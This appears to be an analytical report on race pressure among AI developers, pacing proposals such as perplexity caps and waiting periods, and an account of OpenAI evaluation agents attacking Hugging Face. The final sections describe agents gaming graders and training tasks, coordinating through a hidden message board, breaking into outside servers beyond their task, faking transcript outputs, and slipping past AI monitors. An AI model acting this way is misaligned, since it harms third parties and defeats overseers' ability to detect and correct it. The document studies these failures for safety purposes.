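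"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November based on models it expects to build, although Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold according to its system card. The appendix also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so the question of which situation applies to the company is no longer hypothetical.

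Anthropic's earlier policies also took rivals into account, but they started from strict requirements that Anthropic could relax because of those rivals. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the history. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Since February 2026 Anthropic has started from looser requirements, which it tightens if its rivals are careful or far behind.

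Rivals can also affect a decision when a developer considers marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose. A company might believe that AI is very dangerous and still release a model because similar ones are already available. Each developer could make this argument honestly about its own model while the total risk kept growing. Anthropic has made the argument somewhat harder for itself to use. If it relies partly on marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

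Other companies have also promised to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted some of these promises in an August 2026 letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Meta wrote in 2025 that it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger. Sanders also quoted OpenAI's rule for models at its Critical level and Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause, which Anthropic had dropped six months before the letter.

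### The argument over dropping the pause

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Companies are unlikely to describe race pressure much more directly than that. But Anthropic gave two other reasons when it announced the change. It said the science of evaluation was too weak to show whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, so the company could not make a convincing public case for everyone to act. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation. Anthropic conceded that its higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It said the main danger, in which it pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, had not happened yet.

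Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy and has defended the change at length. According to Williams and Freund, he argues partly that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger. If staff had concluded that a model was over the next threshold, the company would have had to add very expensive safeguards or stop, so there was pressure to conclude that it wasn't. Karnofsky also argues that some of the stricter security standards can't currently be met, and that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

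Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and still see real drawbacks in it. Breaking a public promise to pause would have embarrassed Anthropic and might have brought in regulators. Keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they think Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone.

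They side narrowly with Karnofsky, because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have kept the promise and prefer honesty to a pledge it would break. They seem right about honesty, but they concede the point about race pressure. It is less clear that the change ended the reluctance to declare a threshold crossed. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The old incentive could explain the disagreement, or the threshold may just be hard to measure.

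Events have also weakened the claim that no company can slow down alone. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested this around the time of the change. But by the start of September, Anthropic had paused some of its training after its models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The six-week delay to pretraining followed in November.

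So one developer can slow down by weeks and still compete, but none has tried slowing down by a year. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every developer, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The gap gives a rough idea of how much rivals affect Anthropic's decisions, though they don't account for all of it, because the 14 days are an experiment that Anthropic may extend. Amodei evidently thinks a wait of two months or more would be worthwhile, but he has not imposed one on his own company. Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. A few hours of trading prove little, but investors did not obviously punish the company for going slower.

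### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which more than 1,200 people had signed within about a day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on the rules and technical means for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes them as wanting the means to do so if it ever became necessary. Their reason was that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

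These people are well placed to know, but the explanation is also convenient for them, since it puts much of the blame on other companies. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence that staff feel race pressure, but it doesn't name any precaution that a company skipped because of that pressure. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that developers should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

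Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's post on pacing, denies that frontier developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that both stopped. He thinks that continuing has become so dangerous that stopping alone is rational, and that one company stopping would make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz was not ready to agree but had become much less sure that Irving was wrong.

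The race model partly supports Irving's argument. When the leader refused to race in the example above, the follower could be more careful and the risk fell to 20%. But that follower understood the danger perfectly and wanted to avoid it. Anthropic, by contrast, expects that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. They disagree largely about who would lead after a pause. Irving's argument is strong if the new leader takes the risk about as seriously as Anthropic does, but if it thinks the risk is negligible, a pause might only change which company has the accident.

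### Telling the causes apart

What companies say about their rivals is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to settle why any particular precaution is missing. Three questions help.

1. Would the gap close if every rival stopped work tomorrow? If it would, race pressure is probably the cause. If the developer would still skip the precaution, something else is going on.
2. Does anyone know how to do the missing thing? RAND has a stricter standard than Level 4, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. Anthropic quotes RAND's own verdict that this standard is "currently not possible". The disappearance of OpenAI would not change that.
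3. Do developers under similar pressure differ? Williams and Freund found in March 2026 that only Anthropic published structured reports explaining why it was going ahead despite the risks, with its internal models included. Anthropic was in the same race as everyone else, so the race can't be a sufficient reason for the others not to do it.

The first question is a thought experiment, and the best evidence on it comes from cases where a company slowed down alone or said what it would do if the same rules applied to everyone. The third question needs care because developers also differ in money, staff and models.

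With these questions, most gaps can be put down to one or more of five causes:

| Cause | What it means | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | The developer fears that a rival will get ahead | It would take the precaution if rivals had to do the same, or if it had a long lead |
| Immature science | Nobody yet knows how to do the missing thing well | No developer does it, however much time or money it has |
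| Organisational failure | The company could have done it but planned badly, communicated badly or made a mistake | The method is known and affordable, and others manage it or the company soon does |
| Cost and profit without rivals | The precaution costs the company more than the company gains from it | A monopoly would skip it too |
| Secrecy and law | Confidentiality or legal rules stand in the way | The people who need the information exist but may not see it or share it |

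Commercial pressure is easy to confuse with race pressure. A company without competitors would still earn money sooner by releasing sooner, and if something went wrong, outsiders would bear much of the harm. Anthropic distinguishes the two when it admits that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

When a technology is new, organisational failure can look like a lack of science. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. Restricting what a program can reach and checking the logs are old techniques. But the staff may have overlooked the problem because they were in a hurry, in which case the race is partly to blame.

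Rivalry also accounts for some secrecy. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A company that redacts a trade secret is protecting itself from rivals, and would have less reason to do so if they stopped racing, though export controls and national security rules would still apply. Competition law might also hinder developers from sharing safety practices and agreeing on delays. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, wants a narrow exemption to allow both.

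Immature science is the easiest of the five to misuse as an excuse, because it can explain why a precaution doesn't exist without explaining why a developer went ahead without it. When Anthropic's tests could not show whether its models had become dangerous in biology, it added the stricter safeguards anyway. The knowledge needed to secure models against the most capable states is also missing, but Anthropic has kept developing more powerful models, and the main reason it gives for not promising to wait is that others might not wait either. Rivalry therefore explains much of the decision to proceed, even though immature science explains why the protection is missing. An unhurried developer would lack the protection too, but it could keep its models below the level at which they would need it.

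More time would help with some missing precautions but possibly not with others. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter, listed what he would do if development were slower, and Mowshowitz quotes this list too. Thomas would investigate individual incidents in depth with outside auditors, which people already know how to do. He would also like much better interpretability and a "vastly better science" of how AI behaviour develops, but nobody can say how many months those would take.

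The race can also keep the science immature. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models would help someone working with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and part of the problem, Anthropic explains, is that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. Researchers know how to run the trial, but testing last year's model can't show whether this year's is safe. The faster developers release new models, the less they can learn from any careful study about the one they are about to release.

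## Raising capability in small steps

A careful study of one model would stay useful for longer if the next model were only slightly more capable. Suppose a developer has spent months learning how a model behaves, where its safeguards fail and how far it gets in a simulated cyberattack. Those results are a fair guide to what a slightly stronger successor will do, and the safety case needs only modest changes, but the developer would mostly be guessing about a far stronger one.

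Small steps can also make warning signs appear earlier. A model that is almost able to break out of a test environment will probably make some clumsy attempts, which staff can study while the damage is still small. A developer that skips this stage may first see the ability in a model that is already good at it.

Small steps don't always work. Some abilities may arrive suddenly even when the step is small, and a model might conceal its aims well from the beginning. Developers also learn very little from small steps if they don't stop to look at the results.

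In October 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, described an ideal process with pauses at its center. If the world shared Karnofsky's view of the risks, regulation would pause all work on making AI more capable until it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe. Work would pause again before anyone went beyond that point. Karnofsky thought it plausible that this sequence of small scale-ups and pauses should last for decades. Nobody could set the length of a pause in advance, because it would depend on when people had learned enough to continue.

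### Anthropic's fourfold rule

To keep steps small, a developer has to measure them. Effective compute is the number of computing operations used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. If a developer doubles the number of operations and also finds an algorithm that needs half as many for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

The adjustment matters a lot in practice. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 uses that figure to decide which developers it covers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that governments were writing laws that assumed more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just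 as companies were turning to other methods.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for testing models for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Because that margin was larger than the fourfold growth allowed between tests, training could continue while staff ran the tests.

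In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the time limit from three months to six. It explained that the shorter limit had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and over improving their methods. The complaint is reasonable, since a shallow test every quarter may be worth less than a good one twice a year. But the company had to choose between frequent and thorough tests only because it kept improving the model during testing. An unhurried developer could pause those improvements until a thorough test was finished.

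Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold rule and instead publishes a risk report every three to six months. Even the old rule was weaker than Karnofsky's idea, because it required a test after each fourfold step and a stop only if the result was bad.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that developers should track how well their models predict, because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

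Perplexity measures this on text the model hasn't seen. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model gives a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

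OpenAI had never published these values for its models before. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main ones. The last two columns below convert them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
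| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Many tokens are easy to guess, so much of the improvement behind these seemingly tiny differences probably comes from the hard ones, which require some understanding of the text.

The recent rate of improvement is more striking than the log-perplexity values themselves. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had measured on its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's window would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with around three years at the old one.

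Pachocki asks other developers to agree on how to evaluate models in that window, and how to attack the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses such a model. He also asks them to adopt common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which he expects to keep getting less reliable.

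This is close to what Karnofsky described, with a number that sets how far each step goes and a condition for taking the next one. But Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki also doesn't know what the next abilities will be. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. That makes any particular limit somewhat arbitrary, but it is also a good reason to approach the next range slowly.

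### What a cap would miss

Log-perplexity values aren't directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the negative log-probabilities of the tokens add up to 99 for each model. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.99. If the other splits it into 130, its log-perplexity is 0.76. Tokenization alone would account for the whole gap between GPT-3.5 and the model that did groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and they are probably right, since one can divide by the number of characters instead. Davidmanheim complained that a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave rivals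 to ask for the correction.

Cheating is harder to prevent. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A developer who wanted to cheat would use a less obvious method.

The most serious objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, took this up on 4 December, when he published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Faisal reports their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities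 Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three are almost equally good at predicting text. OpenAI got the extra 22 points from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses are nearly identical, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

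Kaplan's other two objections are that a developer could easily make its loss look worse, and that a cap might push companies towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says Kaplan thinks this push would be dangerous because Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap could therefore move effort into the stage of training where models are most likely to learn to misbehave.

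Ivanov estimated that a cap might at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate is based on 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The uncertainty around the 52% is wide (35% to 75%), and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

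Kaplan's figures suggest it could be too optimistic. OpenAI released o3 about eleven months after GPT-4o, and a 22-point gain in that time is faster than the long-run frontier trend of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov takes from Epoch's method. A perplexity cap would have done nothing in that period. It would do more now, because pretraining has started improving quickly again. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge leap by GPT-6.2. But Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz also cites, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on little data.

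Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects to limiting models by capability because researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the cap held. If the cap ended, or if another country stole those algorithms, capability could jump by everything gained in the meantime. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power, or make developers wait before they use a new model. This is a strong objection to any plan that stops training runs but lets research continue at full speed, since the pause would make the next step larger.

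Kaplan doesn't reject shared limits, but he would track loss together with three other measures: a model's capability at the end of training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the numbers. These measures cover most of what perplexity misses, but Kaplan also doesn't say at what values anyone should stop.

### How fast the steps are coming

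The last of Kaplan's measures has already caused the most alarm. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

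The main public evidence is the same internal index that Kaplan used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

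nostalgebraist (2024) suggests another possible explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024 and still in use. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but it also saw evidence that outsiders can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge between the two explanations, and the public figures alone don't rule out nostalgebraist's.

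In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By the end of November, however, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

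Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, in effect a doubling of the pace of progress. The policy's example uses effective compute. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace fits two years of growth into one, which makes the yearly increase 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

Here is what the two rates do to the intervals that developers have used, or that an unhurried one might use:

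| | At 9-fold a year | At 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for a fourfold step | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Growth in 75 days (OpenAI's recent interval between Astra models) | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Growth in six months (Anthropic's former time limit) | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Growth in 14 months (the unhurried interval) | 13-fold | about 170-fold |

At the normal rate, a test every six months would have caught every fourfold step. At the doubled rate, a model could grow ninefold between tests. Anthropic's old safety margin was a factor of six, but a model that only just passed one test could grow fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of 1.5. Growth by that factor takes about 67 days at the normal rate and 34 at the doubled rate, and the company would have needed to finish testing and stop training in that time.

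These figures only illustrate the problem. METR measured a doubling in benchmark points, which matches a doubling in the growth of effective compute only if multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points.

Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR had gone further a few days earlier. Based on the report and the text of the policy, it appeared to her that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones.) In August, Anthropic had publicly put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two, although METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's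 own indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's error range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. An unhurried developer would slow down well before it was debatable whether it had crossed the threshold.

### Amodei's speed limit

The speed limit in Amodei's second essay is the waiting period before a developer may do AI research with a model that advances the frontier. It is meant to address recursive self-improvement by giving people a chance to examine a new model before it helps build its successor.

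This avoids some of the problems with perplexity. A regulator can count days more easily than it can compare losses, and changing the balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning doesn't shorten the wait. The wait also slows research, at least a little, which partly answers Stein-Perlman's objection. But someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier, and to check inside the company that nobody is using them early.

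The limit also doesn't restrict the size of a step. A developer could wait 90 days and then train a model with 100 times the effective compute. Amodei treats the pacing of the frontier as a separate principle, and 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan sees his measures as something to combine with the waiting period.

In the unhurried calendar, a new model does no work on its successor during testing, inspection and outside review, which take eight months altogether. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of two or three months, and Anthropic currently waits 14 days.

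Amodei rejects a full pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His belief about safety matters most here, since an unhurried developer has no rival state to fear. Such a developer would still want to know what evidence could change Amodei's mind, and how large a step it could take before looking for that evidence.

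### Why nobody limits the step

Because releases are frequent, the public gets AI in fairly small increments. Even at the doubled rate, growth over 75 days is about 2.5-fold, well below the fourfold step that used to trigger Anthropic's tests.

Frontier developers don't stop between steps, and none has published a rule that fixes the size of its next step and requires it to understand the result before taking another. The public also can't see all the steps, because companies use models internally that they haven't released. Mowshowitz observes that the acceleration at Anthropic is hard to make out from public models alone, and that adding internal ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A developer that took one fourfold step in effective compute every 14 months would increase it about 3.3-fold a year, far below the 9-fold rate in Anthropic's example of normal progress.

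Immature science explains part of the gap. Nobody has a measure that covers all of training and is hard to cheat, nobody can predict which abilities the next step will bring, and the milestone Pachocki wants developers to wait for may need a monitoring method that doesn't exist yet. But a developer doesn't need a perfect measure to be cautious. Anthropic had a usable rule in 2023 and could have responded to doubts about the measurement by choosing a smaller step.

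Rivalry between companies causes much of the secrecy that has made the science worse. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's perplexity shows competitors more clearly where it stands. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that could speed up other developers, and it published its loss curve a month later, after OpenAI had published first. A company without competitors could have shown outside scientists both measurements years ago.

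Race pressure best explains why there is no stop. Pachocki and Amodei both evidently think more restraint would be worthwhile if rivals had to show it too. OpenAI could still adopt a first limit now. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, backs the proposal, and Stanciuc reports that he has also said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI came close to acting on that principle when it paused some of its training in August, but the pause followed a serious incident.

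Profit probably plays a part as well. A model that doubles the speed of research is valuable to any company, so even a monopoly would be tempted to use it as soon as training ended. If OpenAI and Google disappeared, Anthropic might wait the two or three months that Amodei proposes for everyone, but there is less reason to expect it to wait eight months.

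## Supervising training and the company's own use of its models

A model can do damage well before the developer decides how soon to use it for research. During reinforcement learning, thousands of copies may already be running code on the developer's computers, and if nobody monitors them, the developer may be teaching the model to misbehave.

An unhurried developer would start by checking the training tasks. Staff or an older model would confirm that each task is possible with the tools provided, then try to get full marks without doing the work. The developer would repair any task that failed either check. These checks would miss some bad tasks, so the developer would also reward the model in training for reporting broken ones.

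The developer would record everything the model wrote and did, on a system the model couldn't reach. Staff couldn't read all of it, so other AI systems would do most of the reading, while people looked at the alerts and a random sample of the rest. If staff saw behaviour they couldn't explain, they would pause the run until they could. These pauses would be expensive because they would leave hardware idle, and most would probably be for false alarms.

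Before staff used the model for ordinary work, it would have to pass a safety assessment as thorough as the one before release. As Anthropic's policy points out, a misaligned model widely used inside an AI company could manipulate how the company trains its successors, and also the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Some internal models never reach customers, including the one responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a check done only before release would miss them.

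### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. In ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it left out the safeguards that protect its public products.

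OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on a task with its own tools. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all shared an internal store of software packages, and some found a way to leave notes for one another there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

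The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the grader to check that they had found the flag in the intended way. According to METR, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had found a flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had.

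The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them together with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the group. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that over 90% quickly joined in. A few refused. One hesitated because Hugging Face was a real company and not part of the exercise, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation.

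OpenAI traced much of this behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program it could test but not see. It got into the place where OpenAI had stored the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, using an interface that couldn't set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

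The message board also started in training. On 12 May an agent that couldn't open a file left a note asking other agents to upload it, and within a day others were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure a model can solve every task as intended. That is believable, and it is a good reason to watch closely what models learn from the faulty tasks.

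### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI took 68 days from that first note to realize that something was badly wrong. During that time, its staff saw parts of the problem at least three times.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board in training and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but training went on |
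| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package store and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package store until it failed | Responders found the break-in, rebuilt the store and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
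| 8 July | Returned to the internet and built a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice; Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | Another alert led staff to stop the evaluation |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible. It found out on 20 July, when staff investigating the previous day's alert came across Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI therefore learned of the attack a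 week after it ended, and only because the agents had since broken into more of OpenAI's own systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The decision on 27 June to continue the run is the hardest to defend, because responders had already worked out that agents were using a message board they weren't supposed to have. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

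The response on 5 July was better but too narrow. The security team treated the event as an ordinary break-in, closed the route the agents had used and removed the exposed credentials. OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or what it meant, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Nobody seems to have delayed the restart to ask why the agents were doing this, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of it.

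An unhurried developer would have paused each time until somebody could explain the behaviour, and any one of those pauses would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding, but not these evaluations. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though OpenAI made the comparison after improving its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. An alert also has to lead to action, and staff had two weeks to act on the one from 27 June.

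### Logs that someone has to read

METR's investigation suggests how hard it is to read logs on this scale. METR received about 1,300 extremely long agent transcripts and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. In six days, it used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, though the credits also paid for other analysis. Routine monitoring should cost much less per transcript, since it only has to detect that something is wrong, but OpenAI runs far more than 1,300 agents.

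The AI readers were also sometimes too lenient. Commenters on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quote a footnote about an attacking agent that had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The first AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. METR relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. One commenter worries that a company employee who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents will see only summaries written by models that may favor the agents.

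Agents can also tamper with the record. METR found that about 7% of its transcripts contained outputs the agents had faked, apparently all in small tests, and it could not rule out that it had missed better fakes. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, though the two may refer to different logs or different attempts. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, so investigators could use it to follow what they were doing.

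### What OpenAI changed

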